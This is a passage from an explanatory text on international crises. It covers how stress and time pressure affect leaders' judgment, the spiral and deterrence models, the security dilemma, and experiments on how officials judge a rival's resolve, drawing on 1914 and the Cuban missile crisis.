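Governments need time to learn from each other's offers and warnings, but in a crisis they may have only days or hours. *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2014) follows the common definition of a crisis as a situation that policymakers did not anticipate, in which they see a serious threat to basic values and feel pressed to act quickly. Some psychologists and political scientists hold that these conditions damage judgment, so that leaders reason worst when mistakes are most dangerous. If so, a threat that intensifies a crisis could also make the target's leaders less able to weigh that threat.

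### What stress is supposed to do

George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, describes psychological stress as the anxiety or fear people feel when they see a severe threat to something they value. Leaders in a crisis fear for their country, their reputation and their party, and a long crisis exhausts them. Under acute stress, people overlook important facts and conflicts among their goals. They consider fewer options and tend to fall back on ones that worked before, whether or not these suit the present case. They think less about long-term consequences, and they come to believe that they have no options left but that the opponent could still prevent a disaster.

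Stress does not always make leaders aggressive. A leader who is used to negotiating may cling to negotiation. War is more likely when a government's only prepared plan is an attack, because its leaders may adopt it for lack of time to think of another.

Milder stress can improve performance, since people who see a threat become more alert and look harder for information. Psychologists often draw the relationship as an upside-down U, in which performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls. George warns that the turning point varies with the person, the task, the occasion and the group. This makes the curve hard to test on historical cases, because a researcher can always say that a leader who decided well was under moderate stress.

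Beyond the turning point, people may fail in different ways. Janis called one of them hypervigilance, a panicky search for a way out in which a person shifts rapidly between options and seizes on whichever seems to offer immediate relief. Suppose the defender of the disputed valley gives its neighbour until morning to withdraw. If the neighbour's prime minister is hypervigilant, he or she might order a withdrawal at midnight, cancel it at one and approve an air strike at three because a general has just suggested it. A prime minister given to defensive avoidance would dismiss the ultimatum as a bluff. The hypervigilant leader takes the warning seriously but handles it badly, so a further warning could be believed and still make matters worse.

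### The messages of July 1914

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, tested part of this account on diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain. Coders recorded each passage in which a policymaker treated time as important or described a government's options. The coders' reliability was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal volumes of documents, then compared the periods up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August, when stress was presumably highest.

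In the summary that George quotes, time pressure became more prominent as stress increased, and leaders concentrated on immediate consequences. They often disregarded information that did not fit their expectations. They saw fewer and fewer options for themselves and their allies but thought their adversaries were relatively free to choose. The Kaiser telegraphed the Tsar that the Tsar could still avert the disaster, while Russian leaders thought the same of Germany and Austria-Hungary.

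A government has a strategic reason to say that it has no choice, because then only the opponent can back down. Holsti considered whether the leaders were only posturing in this way, but he found that the most private documents differed little from the rest, which makes posturing an unlikely explanation.

A harder problem is that their options really were shrinking. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Some officials also closed off options on purpose. Once the Tsar had agreed to general mobilisation, his foreign minister told the general in charge that he could smash his telephone and disappear for the day, so that the Tsar could not change his mind. A calm observer reading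 the same documents would also have concluded that there was little time and few choices.

Holsti's study also covers only one crisis, which ended in war, so it cannot show whether leaders think differently in crises that end peacefully. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) compares the two kinds of crisis for one type of distortion. In 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents increasingly exaggerated the language of power in the other side's statements and toned it down in their own side's. Winter contrasts this with American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis.

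### How complex leaders' statements are

Researchers have compared more crises by scoring texts for integrative complexity, a measure of how many viewpoints a text recognises and how well it connects them. In *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003), a passage scores 1 if it treats an issue as having only one side and 3 if it accepts at least two views as legitimate. Higher scores go to passages that relate the views to each other, for example by weighing a trade-off. "The neighbour always backs down" would score 1, while "The neighbour may back down, but it also has good reasons to fight" would score about 3.

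Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of government messages from five crises. Two led to war, in 1914 and 1950, and three ended peacefully: the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Complexity was significantly lower in the crises that led to war. It fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax, but rose as the 1962 crisis did. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, found a similar fall in the complexity of United Nations speeches on the Middle East in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973.

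Prolonged strain may explain part of this pattern. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general in the American Civil War, scored 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 and 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army weakened. His score recovered as soon as he decided to surrender.

But a leader who has already decided on war also has less reason to discuss both sides. Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, suggest that a drop in the complexity of a government's statements may help predict that it will attack. The victim's statements show no such drop. This difference fits either explanation, stress or a prior decision, because only the attacker knows that war is coming and only the attacker has made the decision. In Egypt, Sadat had settled on a limited war many months before October 1973, so the tension of the final weeks cannot have caused his choice.

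Leaders may also simplify what they say to look firm, since a threat full of qualifications is less convincing. If so, their public statements should be simpler than their private ones. The 2003 review by Suedfeld and colleagues counts two studies that found this difference and three that did not. *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995), one of the two, found that American leaders' private remarks were significantly more complex than their public ones. A rival who judged their thinking by their speeches would have underestimated its complexity.

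Newer work covers many more crises and gives the stress account mixed support. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government of the three main great powers*, found that leaders' statements were less complex in crises that began with violence, as the account predicts. But they were more complex when leaders faced a threat of grave damage or a threat to the state's existence, the opposite of what it predicts. Low complexity went with more extreme responses, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for how the crisis began and how grave the threat was.

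Morrison's 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence in international crises*, tested whether complex thinkers avoid violence by finding solutions or simple thinkers avoid it by looking resolute enough to deter. Lower complexity was associated with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which favours the first idea, but the result for who started the violence was not significant. Morrison scored leaders' texts by computer, and Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, found that automated scoring lost enough accuracy to justify the slower human method for predicting how crises end.

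Complex thinking also does not guarantee good judgment. Neville Chamberlain's thinking was comparatively complex at Munich in 1938, yet Hitler, whose statements scored low on complexity, outmanoeuvred him.

### Does good procedure produce good outcomes?

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) looked for seven symptoms of defective decision making, taken from Janis and Mann's book, in 19 international crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. The symptoms included considering few alternatives and neglecting the risks of the preferred one. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

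In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) rechecked the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases studied by Herek and colleagues. New evidence made the study's sources look incomplete, and Welch questioned both its conclusions and its standards for a good procedure. Herek and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. An error in one case does not overturn a pattern across 19, but the other crises were less well documented, so their codings may well be less reliable. Records can leave out important decisions, such as Kennedy's private promise about the missiles in Turkey, which most of his own advisers did not know about.

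Hindsight could also produce some of the correlation. After a fiasco, journalists and official inquiries look for ignored warnings, and they seldom look as hard after a success. Researchers who rely on those accounts will find more symptoms in the failures, even if the deliberations behind the successes were just as careless.

Even if the correlation is sound, it links procedure to outcome and doesn't show whether stress causes bad procedure. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with 21 experts rating the outcomes. They too found that better handling of information went with better results. But the situation made very little difference to either, while the way the group was organised mattered. An earlier study of the 19 crises, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), likewise traced errors largely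 to leadership and group habits, including leaders who were not impartial and a lack of methodical procedures, and these faults would probably be present outside crises too.

### Careful leaders and sensible haste

According to George, detailed case studies from a project led by the political scientist Michael Brecher found that the quality of decision making often improved in important respects during a crisis, or at least stayed acceptable. These findings give further reason to doubt that crises usually ruin judgment, but nobody could measure directly how much stress the leaders felt, so moderate stress may account for the good results.

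Some leaders did break down. Stalin apparently fell into a depression after Germany invaded in 1941, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to collapse after the Suez expedition failed in 1956. Nehru and Nasser were incapacitated after their defeats in 1962 and 1967. Each collapse followed the disaster, so it cannot have caused it. An official later told George that two important members of Kennedy's advisory group became too passive to do their jobs during the Cuban missile crisis, but that colleagues noticed and took over. Colleagues would be less likely to notice subtler damage and correct it.

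A rational leader may also cut deliberation short. In the starting case, where an unresisted gain is worth 100, a challenger that puts the chance of resistance at 40 percent values attacking at 20. Suppose another week of inquiry would reveal for certain whether the defender will resist. The challenger would then attack only if the defender would not resist, so its expected payoff would be 0.6 × 100 = 60. The inquiry is therefore worth 40, the difference between 60 and 20. If the delay reduces the expected payoff by only 10, the challenger should wait. If it reduces the payoff by 50, perhaps because the defender will discover the plan, the challenger should decide at once.

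Suedfeld's "cognitive manager" model similarly holds that people put more effort into thinking about important problems and less when time and energy run short. In Guttieri and colleagues' study, the complexity of the Kennedy team's thinking rose as the members grasped the problem, then fell as options closed off, though it stayed moderate even at the most dangerous moments. The Kennedy brothers did not show this decline. Unlike most of their colleagues, they knew of the secret deal over Turkey and so had a possible way out to think about.

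A researcher can tell panic from sensible haste by checking whether leaders stopped looking for options while they still had useful time. Kennedy kept the discovery of the Soviet missiles secret for nearly a week and used the time to compare an air strike with a blockade. Robert Kennedy later thought that the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within a day, which suggests that the shortage of time was a greater danger than fear.

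### Stress in the laboratory

Experiments can separate stress from the circumstances that cause it. In Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues' *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (2016), 120 people chose between gambles on two days, each time after either holding a hand in painfully cold water or doing a harmless control task. The stress did not change their choices.

Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, put 55 of 75 volunteers under stress and found that it changed how they handled lotteries with known odds, but not their dislike of unknown odds. A leader who must guess whether an opponent will fight faces unknown odds. There is also little support for the claim that stress makes people shortsighted. A meta-analysis of 11 studies, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found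 no consistent effect on whether people preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance* describes a literature in which stress sometimes slows learning and sometimes speeds it up.

Time limits have somewhat clearer effects than cold water. In simulations described in a 2003 review by Suedfeld and colleagues, people who were short of time made less integrated plans. Results from bargaining experiments are more mixed. Tight deadlines make some negotiators concede sooner, but they can also cause deadlock, especially when the opening demands are far apart, as they often are in a crisis.

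These results are weak evidence about how presidents decide. Most subjects are students who work alone on simple tasks, while leaders have advisers and have usually spent decades learning to decide under pressure, which might make them more resistant to stress. But no laboratory can reproduce two weeks of broken sleep and the fear of nuclear war, so stress could greatly affect decisions in a real crisis even if a few minutes of discomfort had no effect in an experiment.

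### Threats with a deadline

A defender often attaches a deadline to a threat to show that it is serious and to stop the challenger from stalling. The deadline can also reduce the challenger's chance to learn that the threat is real. In the earlier example of misperception, a government attacked because it gave equal weight to an old belief of 10 percent and new evidence for 70 percent. With a week to study the evidence, it might give it three-quarters of the weight and reach an estimate of (0.25 × 10) + (0.75 × 70) = 55 percent, which is high enough to deter it. With only a day, it could keep the equal weights, in which case it would attack. But a deadline may still help if it makes the threat much more convincing, since strong enough evidence can deter even a government that has no time to weigh it fully.

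On 31 July 1914 Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop preparing for war. Russia did not comply, and Germany declared war the next day. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer by the following day, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next morning. The American demand came with a pledge not to invade Cuba and a private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Khrushchev already had an acceptable option. The Russian government in 1914 would have had to halt a mobilisation that its generals thought they could not safely stop, and it would have received nothing in return. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but this contrast fits Janis and Mann's view that people search for options and judge them better while they still have hope of a tolerable solution.

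Defenders also set short deadlines because they fear losing their own forces if they wait. Weapons that can survive an attack reduce that fear, but Holsti doubted that the ability to wait would be enough. In the last week before war broke out in 1914, no government could have crippled another with a sudden blow, yet leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would. Delay is safe only if each side thinks waiting is better than acting at once and believes the other side thinks so too.

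## Threats or reassurance: the spiral and deterrence models

A defender can try to restrain a rival by frightening it or calming it. Jervis described two models behind this choice in his 1976 book on misperception, and in *War and Misperception* (1988) he compared the mistakes that lead to war in each model.

### Two pictures of the rival

In the deterrence model, conciliation encourages an expansionist rival to take more, so firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, threats between states that mainly want security raise fear and hostility on both sides.

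| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| **What the rival wants** | To expand | Mainly to be safe |
| **How it sees the defender** | As a peaceful state that may lack resolve | As a possible attacker |
| **Effect of threats** | Restraint | Fear and counter-threats |
| **Effect of concessions** | Further demands | Less fear, and often concessions in return |
| **Mistake that leads to war** | The rival underestimates the defender's resolve | Each side overestimates the other's hostility |
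| **Advice** | Stand firm | Conciliate |

The deterrence model is narrower than deterrence theory. According to *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser, 1992), the theory in general includes few claims about how expansionist the rival is or how it will interpret concessions, while the model includes definite claims about both.

The basic condition for deterrence fits either model, because one policy can change two of its terms at once. In the starting case, the status quo is worth 0, an unresisted gain 100 and a war −100, and a rival that thinks resistance is 60 percent likely holds back. Suppose the defender makes a concession that raises the value of the status quo to 20, so that a 40 percent chance of resistance is now enough to deter. If the rival takes the concession as weakness and cuts its estimate to 30 percent, it attacks. Sending more troops can fail in the opposite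 way. In the valley example, reinforcing the garrison made the threat more believable but made the status quo so much worse for the challenger that it attacked.

A government that has chosen the wrong model may not realize its mistake. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout, describes a state that punishes a frightened rival, sees it become more belligerent, and concludes that the punishment was too mild. A state that appeases its rival can likewise conclude that it conceded too little.

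The Second World War inspired the deterrence model and the First World War inspired the spiral model, though neither model fits its war very well. Jervis thinks that Hitler would have fought even if he had judged his opponents correctly, and that the great powers of 1914 may have read each other's intentions fairly accurately. Hostility can also mount where the spiral model does not apply. The historian Patrice Higonnet argued that Britain and France stumbled into the Seven Years' War by answering each other's moves in a minor quarrel. Geoffrey Blainey replied that they were fighting over control of North America from the start, and that the early moves were small because each expected an easy victory. The oil embargo on Japan was also part of an escalating exchange of threats, but Jervis thinks those threats mostly revealed goals that were already incompatible.

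Jervis concludes that supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about what a particular rival wants. Governments have found this so hard to discover that they have sometimes asked the rival directly. The United States asked Stalin soon after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler.

### The security dilemma

Intentions are hard to read partly because peaceful and aggressive states often buy the same weapons. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each has to protect itself, and much of what it does for its own safety makes others less safe. This is the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British navy. A navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany began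 building a powerful fleet before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Grey was right, but he overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

Leaders who know their own aims are peaceful tend to miss this effect. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. If the Soviet Union was aggressive, the weapons would be needed, and if it was not, they would only waste some money. This argument leaves out the possibility that a frightened Soviet Union would respond with a build-up of its own.

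### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

In the autumn of 1961 the Kennedy administration tried to make Khrushchev more cautious by letting him know that it had discovered his weakness. He had been falsely claiming nuclear superiority and issuing ultimatums over West Berlin, which the Western powers held inside East Germany. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that officials had realised by early 1961 that the feared "missile gap" was in America's favour. Satellite photographs that summer gave them a better count of Soviet missiles.

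On 21 October Gilpatric told an audience of business leaders in Virginia that an enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction", as quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that President Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. Gilpatric said in a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that one purpose of the speech was to deal with Soviet pressure over access to Berlin.

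About a year later, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Lebow argues that the speech helped provoke the deployment. The few Soviet missiles that could reach the United States took a long time to prepare for launch, so they were useful for retaliation only if the Americans did not know where they were. Gilpatric's confidence implied that the Americans did know. Building better long-range missiles would be slow and expensive, but the Soviet Union already had plenty of medium-range missiles that could hit American cities from Cuba.

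The nuclear balance was lopsided. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995) cites a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union could attack the United States with at most 350 nuclear weapons, compared with an American force of 3,500. The missiles in Cuba would have added fewer than 60 warheads.

Three current and former Soviet officials discussed the decision with American veterans of the crisis in 1987. One thought Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. The other two gave more weight to the nuclear imbalance. One of them, the former speechwriter Fedor Burlatsky, said Khrushchev resented the political use Washington could make of its advantage, and above all the American missiles in Turkey, but did not really fear an American first strike. None of the three mentioned Gilpatric's speech, but all said that American military preparations and boasts of superiority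 had made Moscow feel less secure.

A more aggressive motive is also possible. Jervis's *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) notes that some historians think Khrushchev wanted the missiles to pressure the Western position in Berlin. But Jervis adds that Khrushchev's aims there may have been largely defensive, since he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and prop up East Germany. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, which presents newer Soviet military documents, points to his hubris. A supporter of the deterrence model could point out that Khrushchev thought Kennedy inexperienced and weak.

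The speech was therefore probably one influence among several. Its effect is difficult to separate from that of the missiles in Turkey or the covert American campaign against Cuba, and Khrushchev might have kept threatening Berlin even if Washington had said nothing. The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that both sides' attempts at intimidation helped cause the crisis. Khrushchev's boasts had led Kennedy to speed up the American build-up, and Kennedy went ahead with the missiles in Turkey, despite considerable opposition inside his government, partly because he feared that cancelling them would look weak. Once the crisis began, however, fear of war pushed both leaders toward a compromise. Lebow and Stein distinguish the strategy of deterrence, which they blame for provoking the crisis, from the reality of nuclear danger, which helped to end it.

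### Spirals between rational states

Psychologists often attribute spirals to bias, since leaders underestimate how threatening they look. Some writers include this in the definition. For example, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds. But Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that an arms build-up can give a rational rival good reason to be more afraid.

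Suppose two states must each decide whether to arm. A state that mainly wants security values mutual restraint at 3, arming while the other restrains at 2, both arming at 1, and restraining while the other arms at 0. If *q* is the chance that the other will restrain, restraint is worth 3*q* and arming is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Restraint is better only if

$$3q > 1 + q, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

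Both states could have their favourite outcome, but each will arm if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

Now suppose one of them thinks there is a 75 percent chance that its rival wants only security and a 25 percent chance that it is greedy, meaning that it would rather exploit restraint than return it. A greedy rival will certainly arm. A security-seeker will arm a quarter of the time, perhaps because it fears some third country. The chance that the rival shows restraint is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, which is high enough for the state to show restraint too. But suppose the rival arms. Out of 100 such rivals, about 19 security-seekers and all 25 greedy states would have armed, so the chance that this one is a security-seeker drops to 19 in 44, or 43 percent. The state now arms too, which gives its rival, which may have been harmless, the same reason to become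 more suspicious, even though neither has misread the evidence.

A state needs more trust to show restraint when a mistake would hurt it more. If being the only one to restrain is worth −2 instead of 0, a state must be 75 percent confident that the other side will restrain too, but if it is worth 0.5, 33 percent is enough. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait to see what a troublesome power intended, while Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and might be in grave danger by the time it found out. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs, which Britain rejected.

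Rational states can also build trust. In Kydd's later work, two states face a small decision before the main one. Suppose each thinks the other only 20 percent likely to be a security-seeker, so restraint in the main decision looks hopeless. They first decide whether to restrain in something less important, such as the number of troops on one stretch of border, where the payoffs are the same but scaled down. Unlike a security-seeker, a greedy state prefers arming against a restrained rival, which it values at 3, to mutual restraint, which it values at 2. The table shows the total payoff each kind of state can expect if it assumes that a security-seeking rival will restrain in the first step, that a greedy one will not, and that after mutual restraint a security-seeker will trust the other state.

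| Size of the first step | Security-seeker restrains / arms | Greedy state restrains / arms | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the main decision | 1.46 / 1.12 | 1.44 / 1.14 | Both kinds want to restrain, so restraint reveals nothing |
| Half | 1.70 / 1.60 | 1.60 / 1.70 | Only the security-seeker restrains |
| Equal to the main decision | 2.00 / 2.20 | 1.80 / 2.40 | Neither restrains |

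A greedy state can fake a tiny gesture because it gives up little by making one, while a very large gesture is too risky even for a peaceful state. A medium-sized gesture would require a greedy state to give up too much immediate gain to keep up the pretence. Kydd found that a suitable first step exists at any level of trust, though it has to be smaller when the two sides trust each other less.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for payoffs in the same proportions, up to a dollar in the main round. As Kydd's model predicts, pairs of security-seekers cooperated most often in the main round when the first step was medium-sized, but they cooperated much less than it predicts. When players began with only a one-in-three chance of facing a security-seeker, pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate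 60 to 80 percent of the time even after a medium-sized first step. Students playing strangers for small sums may differ from governments, which can talk and have much more to lose. Still, the game was a favourable setting for the theory, because the players knew exactly what each kind of opponent wanted.

### Ways to reassure a rival

Janice Gross Stein used "reassurance" to mean attempts to reduce the fear and insecurity that can drive a challenge. She identified several forms, the simplest of which is restraint. Before the October 1973 war, as Lebow and Stein recount, Israeli leaders worried that even limited defensive measures might provoke Egypt into attacking by mistake. Their restraint achieved nothing, because Sadat had already decided to attack and was pleased to find Israel unprepared.

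A leader can instead make an irrevocable commitment that requires enough sacrifice to convince a suspicious opponent. In November 1977 Sadat flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament. The visit outraged much of the Arab world and amounted to recognising Israel, so he could not easily have undone it if it had been a trick.

Rivals can also agree to limit their competition. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this in 1972, when they promised to consult each other if peace was in danger. The following year, Brezhnev told Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. He may have thought he was keeping the promise, but Jervis describes how the Americans took his words as a threat and then complained that autumn that Moscow had not warned them of the war. More specific agreements, such as the 1979 treaty's limits on Egyptian forces in Sinai, are less likely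 to be misunderstood this way because compliance is easier to check.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more systematic plan in 1962, known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites a similar step in return. Throughout, it keeps enough force to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government answers firmly but does no more than it has to.

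Announcing a concession matters because rivals easily overlook it. Jervis notes that American leaders drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's agreement to leave Austria in 1955, and that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw hostile motives even in Khrushchev's arms cuts.

The usual evidence for Osgood's plan comes from 1963. In June Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. These events fit the plan, but the missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev only months before, and their governments had been discussing a test ban for years.

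In September 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, for a year after it expired in February 2026, if the United States did the same. But Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and no inspectors were visiting its bases. A promise that a greedy state could make with little sacrifice and break with little risk of discovery is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, even if it is sincere.

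### When concessions invite exploitation

Mikhail Gorbachev made a much more convincing gesture in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would hardly have done that. But a reassured rival may not reciprocate. Jervis attributes to revisionist historians the view that the United States answered Gorbachev's concessions by demanding more until the Soviet Union dissolved.

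Some rivals are also very hard to reassure. Jervis doubts that any reasonable American policy could have satisfied Stalin, who saw capitalist states as inevitably hostile and needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Two states may also face what Jervis calls a deep security dilemma, in which both would give up expansion in return for safety, but they cannot both be safe. If each feels safe only with the larger army, for example, assurances cannot satisfy them both.

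Glaser argues that the two models leave out an important kind of rival, a state that is both greedy and insecure. The deterrence model assumes a greedy state that feels secure, and the spiral model assumes an insecure state that is not greedy. Threatening a state that is both may increase its fear, while concessions may encourage its ambitions. Glaser therefore distinguishes between kinds of military force. Fortifications and other mainly defensive measures can make an attack less attractive without giving a rival much more to fear, whereas forces suited to invasion or a first strike are more likely to alarm it. This distinction is easier to apply when defending a border than when protecting an overseas ally, which may require ships and aircraft that could also attack.

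The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds that concessions are more dangerous when the rival knows its claim is illegitimate, because it will probably conclude that the defender gave in out of weakness. They are also more dangerous when the rival is strong, or when what it receives would help it take more. However, a state that sincerely believes its demand is just may treat firmness as aggression.

### The promise inside a threat

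A government that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces needs a policy that will not be disastrous if its guess is wrong. Jervis recommends combining firmness with promises and a real willingness to consider the other side's interests. Threats already depend on promises. Schelling pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

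In the starting case, a rival that thinks resistance is 60 percent likely expects attacking to be worth −20, so it holds back as long as holding back is worth 0. But if it also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defender will start a war worth −100 to it even if it holds back, then holding back is worth −30, and it attacks. The defender could deploy more weapons and raise the expected chance of resistance to 70 percent, which would make attacking worth −40. But if the same weapons raised the feared chance of an unprovoked war to 50 percent, holding back would be worth −50, and the rival would still attack. The defender would do better to convince the rival that compliance is safe.

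During the Cuban missile crisis, an American threat to destroy the missiles gave Khrushchev a reason to remove them, but if he expected an invasion afterwards, removing them would have left Cuba more exposed. This helps explain why the 1962 settlement included an American pledge not to invade Cuba.

American policy on Taiwan combines threats and assurances in a similar way. Washington arms the island and leaves open whether it would fight for it, while telling Beijing that it does not support Taiwanese independence. In February 2025 the State Department removed that statement from a fact sheet on its website. The department called the change routine, but China's foreign ministry protested and demanded a correction. The protest is evidence that Beijing pays attention to the assurance, or at least finds it useful to hold Washington to it. But we cannot infer from the protest how far the assurance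 affects China's decisions about using force, because a government with no plans to attack would have had the same reason to complain.

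## Experiments on how leaders and officials judge threats

Historians can only estimate how much the American assurance matters in the dispute over Taiwan, because they can't observe the same dispute without it. In an experiment, researchers can describe an invented dispute to a thousand people, randomly vary one detail, and see whether it affects their choices. Few scholars of deterrence ran such experiments in 1989. Since then they have run them on politicians and the public, surveyed officials, and returned to the archives to test rival explanations against each other.

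### From shared biases to measured differences

Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017) write in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* that early behavioural researchers looked for errors that everyone makes and ended up with a long list of biases, but little idea of when each would appear or how large it would be. Scholars of international relations, they add, now more often study how people in the same situation differ.

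The review uses the Iraq War to show why such differences matter. The Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq but held very different beliefs about it, which is hard to explain with a theory that traces disagreement to private information. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks of September 2001 came after Clinton left office and changed what American leaders feared.

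Experiments can present everyone with the same situation. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, measured people's patience and attitude to risk, then asked them about a hypothetical military intervention. More patient people were less sensitive to casualties. More risk-averse people were more sensitive to them, but also to the damage that withdrawal would do to their country's reputation. In the basic inequality, this means that people assigned different values of *W* to the same war.

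Brian Rathbun, Kertzer and Mark Paradis treated rationality as something that varies from person to person. In their experiments, people behaved roughly as rational models predict if they cared mainly about their own payoff and liked to think problems through. Many people lacked one trait or the other. Lebow and Stein had argued that deterrence theories describe decision makers who do not exist. These results suggest that such decision makers do exist, but that a model that assumes everyone is like them will often be wrong.

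Two veterans of the older arguments wrote opposing conclusions to the collection that the review introduced. Stein expected psychology to have more influence this time because it could draw on experiments. Powell, who had formalised Schelling's idea of threats that leave something to chance, worried that the new work would widen the gap between deductive theory and empirical research.

### How people read resolve

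Whether a deterrent threat works depends on what the other side infers from it. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) studied these inferences in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* with a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a case at once to estimate how much each affects people's judgments. Americans who read about countries in a dispute relied heavily on military capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions to judge which country would stand firm. The researchers call these participants "intuitive deterrence theorists".

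This supports Achen and Snidal, since people with no training in the theory used much the same evidence that they should use according to the theory. But respondents thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, which counts against a popular extension of the theory, in which democracies make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who bluff. A group of elite decision makers agreed with the public about democracies and interpreted costly signals similarly.

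In a related experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the same three researchers found that politicians differed in how credible they considered a signal. These differences were more closely related to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. A defender that sends one clear signal may therefore convince one minister in the rival government but not another.

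These experiments test only part of the 1989 dispute. The respondents read a clear list of facts and had no reason to hope for a particular answer, whereas Lebow and Stein were writing about leaders who badly needed to believe that the defender would give way. People may also judge real countries differently from invented ones. Richard Herrmann found that people with strong national attachments attributed worse intentions to a country they disliked than to one they liked, even when the two behaved identically. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings* (2026) examines this problem in perceptions of Chinese resolve during a crisis.

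Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses archives to examine which evidence governments rely on when they judge a rival's intentions. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany and assessments of the Soviet Union by the Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan administrations. Intelligence organisations paid most attention to what they were set up to measure, chiefly the rival's weapons and forces. Leaders relied more on vivid events and their own impressions. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan transformed Carter's view of Moscow, and meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade Reagan that Soviet aims had changed.

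This supports what Jervis had written about the influence of vivid evidence. It also makes it harder to model a government as an actor with a single estimate of its rival, because the president and the intelligence services may be paying attention to different evidence. Personal impressions could mislead, as when Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in 1938 believing that he would keep his word. But they were not always the worse guide, and Reagan's impression of Gorbachev proved more useful than a count of Soviet missiles would have been.

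### When coercion hardens its target

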